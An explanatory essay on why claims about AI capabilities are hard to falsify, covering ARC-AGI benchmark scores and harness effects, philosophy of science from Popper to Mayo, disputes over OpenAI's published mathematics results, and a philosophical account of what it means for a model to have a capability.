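# Why Claims About AI Capabilities Are Hard to Falsify, and How the Timing of Evaluations Affects Confidence in Predictions

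## What a claim about an AI capability says

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system, or AI in general, can or cannot do some kind of task. One example is "AI cannot solve unfamiliar visual puzzles." Developers make such claims when launching products, critics make them when explaining what the products lack, and lawmakers rely on them when deciding which systems need supervision. Whether a capability claim is true can change over time, even though it looks like an ordinary statement of fact that a test could settle. Test results supported the claim about puzzles in the spring of 2025, but by the summer of 2026 it was wrong.

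Part of the explanation is that the technology improved. The rest is that the sentence leaves out most of what a tester would need to know. Whether a claim is falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show it to be wrong, depends on how the speaker fills in those details.

### Models, versions and harnesses

A product such as ChatGPT is built around a model, a program that turns an input, usually text, into an output. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that the developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. Further training changes the numbers and produces a new version of the model, which may keep the same name. The frontier is the most capable systems available at a given date.

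AI models are always tested with some software around them, called the harness, which supplies the prompts, any tools (such as a code interpreter) and the memory that carries over from one step to the next, and sets the number of attempts. Testers also choose settings such as reasoning effort, which is how much intermediate working the model produces before it answers. The exact model version, harness, settings and budget together make up the configuration. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, by the journalist Ananya, gives the example of MMLU, which has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, from anatomy to world history.

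The harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of small games that come without instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI ran its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two different harnesses and compared the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model scored 13.3% with ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. It scored 38.3% with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised the old record.

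OpenAI prefers the higher number. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that harnesses built for the benchmark are off limits but that general settings open to every customer are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize then found a similar gap in its own tests of OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the plain harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Changing the reasoning effort alone moved the plain-harness score between 17.5% and 62.7%. These figures belong to different configurations, so there is no need to pick one as the real score.

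New versions of models come out often. The results table of ARC Prize has 38 entries dated between 9 June and 20 November 2026, about one every four days, and ARC Prize does not test every version. Anthropic and Google account for seven each. Some entries differ from an earlier one by little more than a date stamp. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 72.9% in September on ARC-AGI-2, an older puzzle benchmark in the same series, and the version stamped "1017" scored 78.1% in October. Different models can also share a name. OpenAI's o3 became famous in December 2024 through a preview that scored 76% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and 88% with far more computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* records that OpenAI later confirmed the o3 it released to the public was a different model. The public model scored 53% at medium effort.

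Other changes come with no announcement. Companies that rent out models serve them at endpoints, network addresses where customers' software sends requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. The study requested one fragment of text at a time and recorded the probabilities the model had assigned to it, since a lasting shift in those numbers suggests that the provider has altered something. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total. The changes remain unconfirmed, and two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not discuss them, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

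All but three of the 37 concerned open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The method needs the probabilities, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that only a fraction of public endpoints reveal them, so the count does not show that closed models are more stable. The paper lists the usual motives for an unannounced change (safety updates, lower costs, new infrastructure) and notes that users have no guarantee of getting the same model tomorrow. OpenAI writes in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that it is "continually iterating on our models". The scores given there for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from the ones OpenAI published before.

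### The puzzle sentence, 2025 to 2026

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize launched in March 2025, is a reasonable stand-in for "unfamiliar visual puzzles". Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) show one task in which the rule is to cut out a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and put each into the hole that has its shape. They designed every task to be unique, so that memorising old ones should not help, and the puzzles need neither language nor factual knowledge.

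To find out how hard the puzzles are for people, the team paid 407 participants from a wide range of occupations to try candidate tasks in a conference room. They took 2.7 minutes per task on average. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the successor benchmark, puts the time higher, at about five minutes, ten times as long as the first ARC-AGI took.

The human score depends on how it is counted. The panel as a whole was guaranteed to score 100%, because the team kept a task for the test sets only if at least two people had solved it. Individual attempts succeeded 75% of the time when counted by task and 66% when counted by test grid. The launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025), gives the average panel member's score as 60%.

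AI systems scored far below all of these figures. On launch day, language models that answer without intermediate reasoning scored 0%, and the public reasoning systems scored in single digits. By 14 May 2025, the best score Chollet and colleagues listed was 3.0%, from o3 at medium effort. They treat scores under 5% as noise, and the results of a smaller model give some support for this, since o3-mini at high effort scored 0.0% at launch and 3.0% seven weeks later. Anyone who said in May 2025 that AI could not solve unfamiliar visual puzzles had good evidence.

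The scores then climbed. In December 2025, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported a score of 84.6%, verified by ARC Prize, for a "major upgrade" that kept the name of the product it replaced. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reached 92.5% in July. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, so close to the maximum that the benchmark now hardly distinguishes the leading systems.

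The 3.0% and 92.5% results are less than fourteen months apart. The sentence was true in May 2025, but anyone who repeated it word for word in July 2026 was wrong.

### What the sentence leaves open

The sentence has at least five blanks: which system, in which configuration, on which tasks, at what success rate, and when.

Even at a single date, it matters which system is tested. In October 2026, when the leading models scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize listed a new Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 1.9%, below o3's score seventeen months earlier. Someone who had used no other AI model could repeat the 2025 sentence in good faith.

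ARC-AGI-2 has a simpler configuration than the games of ARC-AGI-3. Under its current policy, ARC Prize gives the model a task and takes back a grid, with no tools and no agent harness. It runs the test once and spends at most $10,000. Effort and budget still vary. At launch, ARC Prize estimated that the o3 preview would score about 4% in its cheap setting and might reach 15–20% if someone spent thousands of dollars per task. It extrapolated these figures from older puzzles that had carried over into the new set, so they deserve less weight than measured scores. But they show that ARC Prize thought the best score of early 2025 depended partly on spending.

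"Unfamiliar visual puzzles" covers much more than one benchmark. On ARC Prize's table, GPT-5.6 scores 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are also unfamiliar and made of coloured grids. So in July 2026 a developer could say "AI can solve unfamiliar visual puzzles", a critic could say that it cannot, and each could cite a score from the same row of the table. Even the word "visual" is doubtful, because people see coloured cells but the underlying data are grids of symbols, and ARC Prize accepts models that cannot process images. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ananya quotes, made the general point in 2024 that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability.

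The success rate is the blank that speakers most easily overlook, because "can" sounds like a yes-or-no matter. For ARC-AGI-2 the choice of threshold moves the date at which the sentence became false by half a year or more:

| What "can solve" requires | When "AI cannot" was false, at the latest |
|---|---|
| A score above the 5% noise level | December 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5, 37.6%) |
| The average panel member's 60% | February 2026 (Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%) |
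| The 85% that ARC Prize set for its grand prize | June 2026 (Claude Fable 5, 89.2%) |
| Every task, like the human panel as a whole | Still true in November 2026 (GPT-6.2, 95.8%) |

The grand prize also has conditions such as hidden tasks and a tight limit on computing power, but the table uses only its threshold. None of the four thresholds is the correct one. The last is a strange standard for "can" because an average person fails it too, but people apply it whenever they treat a single silly mistake as proof that a system lacks an ability.

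With the blanks filled in, the 2025 claim is roughly that, as of 14 May 2025, OpenAI's o3 had solved 3.0% of the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at medium reasoning effort and with two attempts per task. These 120 tasks are called semi-private because ARC Prize does not publish them but has to send them to the companies' servers to run the test. Only an error in the record, such as a wrong answer key, could make this claim false, so it stands whatever any company releases later. The matching claim that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026 is just as permanent and does not contradict the first. It is harder to complete, because ARC Prize's summary table gives one figure for the whole GPT-5.6 family and no reasoning level, so a careful reader would have to look up the configuration.

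The completed sentence stays true, but it covers only one afternoon's test of one system, and hardly anyone cares about that for its own sake. People want to know what AI can do, so they have to generalize from the system that was tested to systems that nobody has tested yet. That generalization is implicit in the short sentence.

### Three things that "AI" can stand for

The size of the step depends on what the speaker means by "AI". If the speaker means one tested model, such as o3 in its May 2025 configuration, the 3.0% result settles the claim permanently.

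A claim that AI cannot do a task may be about the best system now, which is what most people seem to mean in conversation. A single result is not enough to support this claim, since it covers every system at the frontier. Chollet and colleagues tested several leading models and found that none scored above 3.0%. That is decent evidence about the best publicly available systems in May 2025, though companies may have had something better in the laboratory. The same claim made in July 2026 is about different systems, which the old scores do not describe.

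The claim may instead be about any system that could be built. Failures in 2025 could not establish that claim, because they involved only systems that existed then. A single success is enough to refute it, however the system achieves it. By February 2026 a system had solved five of the six puzzles, which refutes the claim if five out of six counts as success.

Speakers switch between the three without noticing. ARC Prize's launch announcement described its tasks as relatively easy for humans and "hard, or impossible, for AI". "Hard" fairly described how the systems of March 2025 performed, but "impossible" reads most naturally as a claim about machines in general, which the scores at the time did not support. Developers also overgeneralize, but in AI's favor, when they present one product's score under one configuration as what "AI" can now do. A customer using a cheaper model, or the same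 model at a lower effort setting, may not get that capability.

Someone choosing a tool needs the first meaning, for the version and settings on offer, and needs the tested tasks to match their own. Anka Reuel, in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, uses the example of the 87% score that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People can base very different claims on this score. Anthropic presents it as evidence of graduate-level reasoning, while one user might take it to mean that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high school homework.

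Regulators have a harder time because they need to use capability claims in more than one sense at once. Reuel notes that Article 51 of the EU AI Act mentions benchmarks as indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk, which brings heavier obligations for its developer. That decision concerns a particular model, so an unannounced update can leave the official file describing a version that customers no longer get. The rule itself has to work for years, but companies will soon replace whatever system was best when legislators set the threshold. Forecasters mostly ask whether any system will do something by a certain date. For them, o3's 3.0% was one result in a trend, and anyone who read it as a fact about AI would have been badly wrong within a year.

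## Which capability claims a test can refute

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted a rule for telling scientific statements from unscientific ones. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (German 1934, English 1959), he proposed that "it must be possible for an empirical scientific system to be refuted by experience". Refutation only has to be possible, so true statements can be falsifiable too.

The rule rests on an asymmetry in logic. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. Popper read the laws of nature as claims that likewise rule something out, and restated the conservation of energy as the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine. The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. One black swan proves that black swans exist, but failing to find one doesn't refute the claim, because there may be one where nobody has looked.

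The same distinction applies to capability claims. "This model cannot do X" is a prohibition, so a single success would refute it. "AI will do X one day" is a claim of existence, and no failed test can refute it because a later system might still succeed. The critic who says "cannot" therefore risks being proven wrong in a way that the enthusiast who says "one day" does not, and deserves some credit for taking that risk even if the claim turns out to be false.

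### Six forms of claim

In the table, S is a system, C a configuration, T a test, r a score and X a kind of task.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "S in configuration C scores r on test T" | A rerun of C with a clearly different score, or an error in the record | A rerun with about the same score |
| "S can do X" | Enough failures to rule out the success rate the speaker named. If the speaker named none, nothing | One success, or a long enough run of them if the speaker named a rate |
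| "S cannot do X" | One genuine success | Nothing completely. Failures lower the highest success rate that is still plausible |
| "No system of this kind will ever do X" | One genuine success by any system of the kind | A proof of impossibility, but no number of failures |
| "AI will do X one day" | Nothing | One success |
| "AI reasons" | Nothing, until the speaker names a result that would count against it | Nothing, until the speaker names a result that would count for it |

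The claim "S can do X" doesn't specify a success rate. If "can" means "has some chance", no finite number of failures contradicts the claim. A customer usually means something closer to "nearly always", and a handful of failures is enough to reject that. Popper accepted that no finite run of results strictly contradicts a statement about probability, so scientists have to agree on when to reject one. The 95% level used below is one such convention.

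Mathematics can sometimes prove that no system will ever do something, which experiments cannot. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, and this applies to AI systems too. Nobody has a comparable proof about visual puzzles or research mathematics. A claim about systems "of this kind" also needs to define the kind in advance. Otherwise, if a language model solves a problem with the help of a proof checker, a critic can decide afterwards that the combination doesn't count as a language model.

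No number of failed tests can refute the claim that AI will solve a problem "one day". The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports that, for about a year, a Stanford mathematician asked OpenAI to try the same unsolved problem on each new reasoning model, and every attempt failed. Each failure was evidence about one model, but a later model could still solve the problem. Adding a deadline makes the claim refutable, which is why forecasters insist on one.

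"AI reasons" is hard to test for a different reason: people disagree about what counts as reasoning. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) acknowledges that a model may appear to reason correctly by mimicking well-formed arguments from its training data. It concludes that we could fully trust the model's arguments only if we reverse-engineered it and found a mechanism that follows the rules of reasoning. Under that definition, test scores can neither confirm nor refute the claim. If "reasons" instead means "solves unfamiliar problems that take several steps", tests can provide evidence, but the claim is then the same as one in the earlier rows.

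### Twenty failures in a row

Suppose a tester gives a model the same task 20 times and it fails every time. If the true success rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{20}$. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

So 20 failures are compatible with a model that succeeds almost 14% of the time, or about one run in seven. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 straight failures, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs. It never reaches zero, so nothing completely confirms "cannot", as noted in the table.

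A 14% success rate is useless if the first answer has to be right, but it is nearly as good as certainty if answers are easy to check, because 50 independent runs at that rate would produce at least one success more than 99.9% of the time. Mathematics with automatic proof checking is close to the second case.

Treating the 20 runs as independent is a strong assumption, because they share a prompt and a harness. If the harness lacks a tool the task requires, every run lacks it, so the bound applies only to that configuration. Twenty runs of one puzzle bound the success rate on that puzzle, while one run on each of 20 puzzles bounds the average rate over puzzles of that sort, some of which the model might solve every time.

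The same arithmetic applies to demonstrations. One success in a single run refutes the claim that a model cannot do a task, but at 95% confidence it shows only that the success rate is above 5%. If the presenter picked the run from an unknown number of attempts, the success does not support the 5% bound either.

### What else a test assumes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself. To predict a measurement, a physicist also relies on theories about the instruments, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these theories is wrong. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general in 1951, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem. The other statements a prediction relies on are called auxiliary assumptions. For a capability claim, they include anything that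 must be true for the test result to bear on the claim.

Going from "the model failed" to "the model cannot do it" means assuming that:

- the answer key is right, and the grader accepts correct answers in an unexpected form
- the harness works, and does not discard notes the model needs, as ARC Prize's harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning
- the prompt, tools and budget drew out the best the model can do
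- the endpoint served the model the tester named
- the task requires X and nothing else that is hard.

The last of these fails more often than one might expect. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, presents a benchmark of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Systems must submit their proofs as computer-checkable code, and Epoch AI warns that writing this code is practically a separate project. A system could therefore solve a problem and still score zero. When an OpenAI model settled one of the problems, the written proof was 18 pages long, and the code that others later produced for it ran to 1.2 million lines.

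A success has auxiliary assumptions of its own:

- the answer was not in the training data
- no person supplied the decisive step
- the scorer did not accept a wrong answer or a trick
- the tester has reported all the attempts
- the task cannot be done without X.

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. The solutions were real, but GPT-5 had found them in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The result refuted the claim that GPT-5 cannot search the mathematical literature, but it did not support Weil's claim that the problems had been unsolved.

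Tests can refute claims even though, as Duhem and Quine argued, they depend on other assumptions, because testers can check most of the assumptions behind them too. They can recheck the answer key, have a person do the task through the same harness, or look for earlier publications, as Bloom did.

### Refinement and rescue

Still, anyone who dislikes a result can blame an assumption, and sometimes they will be right. In the 1840s the planet Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and blamed the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. He later proposed another unknown planet to explain why Mercury's orbit also differed from the theory's predictions. Nobody found that planet, and the error turned out to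 be in Newton's theory.

In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such moves. He called a series of changes to a theory progressive if the changes predict something new and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they only account for results that are already known. Both of Le Verrier's planets were respectable proposals by this standard, because each gave astronomers a place to look. Continuing to believe in the second after decades of failed searches would have been an ad hoc rescue, a change made only to save the theory.

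In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo gives a criterion that is easier to apply to a single result. She holds that data support a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim had it been false. The 20 failures are a severe test of "this model succeeds less than 14% of the time" but a poor test of "less than 5%", because a model that succeeds 5% of the time would still fail all 20 runs 36% of the time.

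Developers often accuse critics of moving the goalposts by naming a task as beyond AI and then discounting it once a system does it. Setting harder tasks can still be fair. ARC Prize has replaced its puzzles twice, each time publishing the new set with a scoring rule while AI systems were still doing badly on it. Each set therefore gave systems a definite way to prove the pessimists wrong, and GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 substantially weakened their case.

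*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes an argument that is harder to refute. It suggests that when a large language model (LLM) beats humans at a reasoning task, the model may have seen many examples in training. When the model fails at a slightly altered puzzle, the paper takes the failure to illustrate what it lacks. Both outcomes fit the argument, so neither was a severe test of it. The paper does make one testable claim, that humans adapt to a twist unlike anything in the training data while the model "may fail". The next round of results could refute this claim if "may" were changed to "usually will" and the critics said beforehand which puzzles count as new. ARC-AGI-2 looks like a fair candidate for this test because its designers made every task unique, although a critic could reasonably ask whether developers had trained on similar puzzles.

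*Semantic Deception* (2025) makes a riskier claim. It found that models struggled with a trivial addition when the meanings of the symbols interfered, and it attributed this to "the nature of LLMs". That conclusion goes far beyond the particular models tested, but a language model that did the same sums reliably under the same interference would clearly refute it. Critics who think the sums are too easy should say so before such a model appears.

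Developers' excuses should also be judged by whether a test could refute them. OpenAI's complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness holds up fairly well, because it named two specific settings and ARC Prize's own tests later supported it. If OpenAI had said only that benchmarks understate what its products can do, no one could have checked the claim.

After the model's latest failure on the Stanford mathematician's problem, Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who had been running the attempts, pointed out that the model now at least recognised that it could not solve it, and called that a big step. It may have been, since a model that reports failure is more useful than one that presents a wrong answer as correct. But the mathematician had asked whether the model could solve the problem. Recognising its limits is a different capability, and a single "no answer" is very little evidence of it.

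Developers can also lower the standard for success. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. It described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on a Columbia University site, objects that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes existence in the weak sense that OpenAI proved, unless it comes with further properties. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but its objection is easy to check because the official description set out what would count as a solution long before any AI system attempted the problem.

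### Mossel's argument about claims of reasoning

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, makes a broader charge. He considers reports that language models have derived new science or reason in ways that resemble human reasoning, and argues that these are not rigorous scientific claims because they fail Popper's criterion. He gives four grounds:

1. **Training data.** The public cannot search what a model learned from. A "discovery" may already be in there, perhaps in another language or formulation, so nobody can establish that it is new.
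2. **Changing models.** Developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment.
3. **Missing transcripts.** Without the full exchange between scientist and model, including earlier chats that the model may have summarised and kept, readers cannot tell who contributed what.
4. **Unreported failures.** If researchers publish only the attempts that worked, the model looks better than it is. Nor do the reports show what the same people would have achieved without it.

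Mossel's remedy is to require the public release of the training algorithm, the training data with a tool to search it, the resulting model and the full transcript.

A claim can be refutable even when the training data is secret. Popper's criterion concerns what a statement rules out, and "this theorem is new" rules out any earlier proof, so one old paper can refute it. Bloom refuted Weil this way, without seeing any of GPT-5's training data. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in August 2026, when OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

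The secrecy makes the claim harder to confirm. If outsiders can search only some of the places where an earlier proof might be, then a claim that survives their search has passed only a mild test in Mayo's sense. Popper also wanted anyone to be able to test a scientific statement, not just the people who made it, so Mossel can fairly cite him on this point.

The remedy may also be too strict. No human mathematician could meet it, since nobody can search everything a person has read or heard. Yet mathematicians regularly credit each other with new theorems, relying on specialists who know the literature. The comparison is imperfect, because a model is trained on far more text than any specialist has read, and its developer has a commercial interest in how the result looks.

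### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. They are an unusually large test case for Mossel's argument and include claimed solutions to many prominent open problems.

Correctness is the part outsiders can check best. Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. If a Lean proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof, what was in the training data or whether the model still exists. Mossel's point about changing models does not apply here, because others only need to reproduce the check.

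At first, most of the results had no machine-checkable proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted machine-checkable code for 127 of the 372 problems, or about 34%. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cited the repository's figure of about 42% of the main results. OpenAI had promised to keep adding Lean proofs, which may explain the difference, though the two figures may also measure slightly different things.

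A Lean proof also leaves one auxiliary assumption untested, that the formal statement means the same as the statement in the paper. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, point to a manuscript in OpenAI's collection whose theorem concerns two-dimensional objects, while the Lean version leaves out the restriction to two dimensions. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the omission. Human experts slip here as well. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), a team translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed them, and an AI audit then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. Qiu and colleagues tested six language models as reviewers of such translations, and the best of them judged 83% of the cases correctly. (Another AI model had supplied most of the reference answers.)

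The mismatch can extend to the proof itself. The same internal model had produced OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) shows that in one step, Lemma 8.6, the Lean code proves a weaker statement than the paper does. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led a study of this mismatch, thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem would stand, but the computer would have checked only the proof in the code, and the one in the paper would still need a human referee.

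On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found it in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

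Infobae's November report still gives three withdrawals. Three out of 722 is not an error rate, because the count depends on how many of the manuscripts anyone has read closely, and some run to 170–200 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 in his field, found seven of them relevant, and found one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. That seems about right given how little the work has been checked.

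Novelty is harder to establish, as Mossel would predict. Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveys 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are famous, and grades the main ideas in each as new, as new combinations of known tools, or as something less. An AI system did the first reading and the literature searches, and Xie calls the verdicts provisional. "Rediscovery without citation" is among the eleven patterns that recur across the survey. Further searching will gradually show which ideas were already in print, but it will not help with unpublished work. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on Navier–Stokes, said it was still unclear whether mathematicians who use such models had unknowingly fed them the information they needed. He and a colleague also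 alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. To check these possibilities, outsiders need records that only the company holds.

What is known about how much people helped the model comes mostly from OpenAI. The company says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The exceptions include two of the headline results, one on the Riemann zeta function and one on the Hodge conjecture, and a person edited the write-up of the first, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but not the prompts, which its advisory group of mathematicians had recommended releasing. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified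 until others can run the model. A full record might even make the model look better, because several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the more specialised questions and suspect that the model posed them itself.

OpenAI has released part of what Mossel wants to know about its failures. When it published the ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. In October, OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 problems. Counting the 372 families as successes gives a rate of roughly 9%, but this figure is imprecise because some of the results are partial and OpenAI chose the problems. It has not said which problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland wants that list published. It would be useful well beyond this dispute, since each problem on it would provide a specific claim about what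 AI cannot do, which the next model could refute by solving the problem.

The remaining claim, which Mossel cares about most, is that models reason in ways that resemble human reasoning. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) tests a narrow version of it by comparing the structure of Lean proofs from 96 of OpenAI's projects with that of proofs in mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. Proofs often repeat an argument that could have been proved once and reused. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible savings from such reuse, compared with 73% for mathlib's. Intermediate claims made the proof longer in 40% of OpenAI's proofs and 13% of mathlib's. A test can therefore refute the claim that these proofs are built the way human ones are, and these results count against it. The differences may partly reflect editing, since mathlib's maintainers polish its proofs for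 reuse. A Lean proof also need not follow the route by which the model found the result.

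## When a failed test shows that a system cannot do something

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so the lower score understated what the model could do. Elicitation is evaluators' term for trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the performance better elicitation would produce.

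Anyone who infers "cannot" from a failure assumes that this gap is small. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how hard the testers worked and on what "can" means.

### Would it succeed if it tried?

Philosophers have argued about what it means to say that a person can do something since at least G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. According to one long-standing proposal, the conditional analysis, a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. A swimmer who is asleep, for example, can still swim. Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt this analysis to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, roughly, a model can do any task it would reliably succeed at if it "tried".

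They use an imaginary vase expert called Kevin to explain what the definition has to achieve. Kevin may misjudge a Ming vase because the light is bad, so a failure does not prove that he lacks the ability. Nor does getting every vase right prove that he has it, since he may have seen them all before and memorised the labels. A single right answer could also be luck, just as a program that picks words at random will occasionally produce the correct answer to any question.

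To apply this to a language model, testers have to decide what counts as part of the model and what counts as background conditions. Harding and Sharadin count only the model's core function, which takes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words) and scores every token that could come next. They treat everything else as background conditions, including how software splits text into tokens, the rule for picking a token from the scores, the prompt, the tools and the developer's content filters. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. If evaluators held some feature fixed in every test, it would make sense to count it as part of the model, and if the surrounding software became complex enough, Harding and Sharadin would treat the whole system as a new model.

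An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was aimed at that task. The model does not have to want anything. Harding and Sharadin suggest checking for an attempt by altering the input. Suppose a user asks "What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. If the model was adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the user had written "Whatever I ask, output 57" before the question, the answer would still be 57 after the change to 24, which would show that the model was not adding. An attempt can still be wrong, so a model can pass both checks and be bad at arithmetic.

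The resulting procedure has four steps:

1. Choose tasks and decide what counts as success.
2. Run the tasks under several different sets of background conditions.
3. Discard the outputs that were not attempts, using a check fixed in advance.
4. See whether the model succeeds reliably on the remaining tasks under at least one set of conditions. If it does, it can do the task. If no such set exists, it cannot.

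Write $B$ for a set of background conditions and $r$ for the success rate that counts as reliable. Then:

$$\text{can:}\quad P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}, B) \ge r \ \text{ for some } B$$

$$\text{cannot:}\quad P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}, B) < r \ \text{ for every } B$$

One success is enough to show that a system can do a task, but a claim that it cannot covers every prompt, tool and budget, and testers only ever try a few of these. The strength of the evidence for an inability therefore depends on how thoroughly testers searched for conditions under which the model would have succeeded.

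The analysis has some problems, several of which Harding and Sharadin raise themselves. The check for trying needs a change to the input that makes no difference to the task, but in translation nearly every change makes a difference. The check is also based only on behaviour, so it cannot separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour, such as understanding a text and exploiting statistical patterns in it. To tell such abilities apart, researchers may have to examine what happens inside the model.

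Safety training is a harder case. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. Harding and Sharadin think this usually leaves the ability in place and makes the model try less often, because a clever prompt or a little further training brings the behaviour back. But suppose the training worked so well that no prompt ever produced hate speech again. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that conditional is even definitely true or false. As a possible fix, they mention also requiring that the model have an available action that would lead to success.

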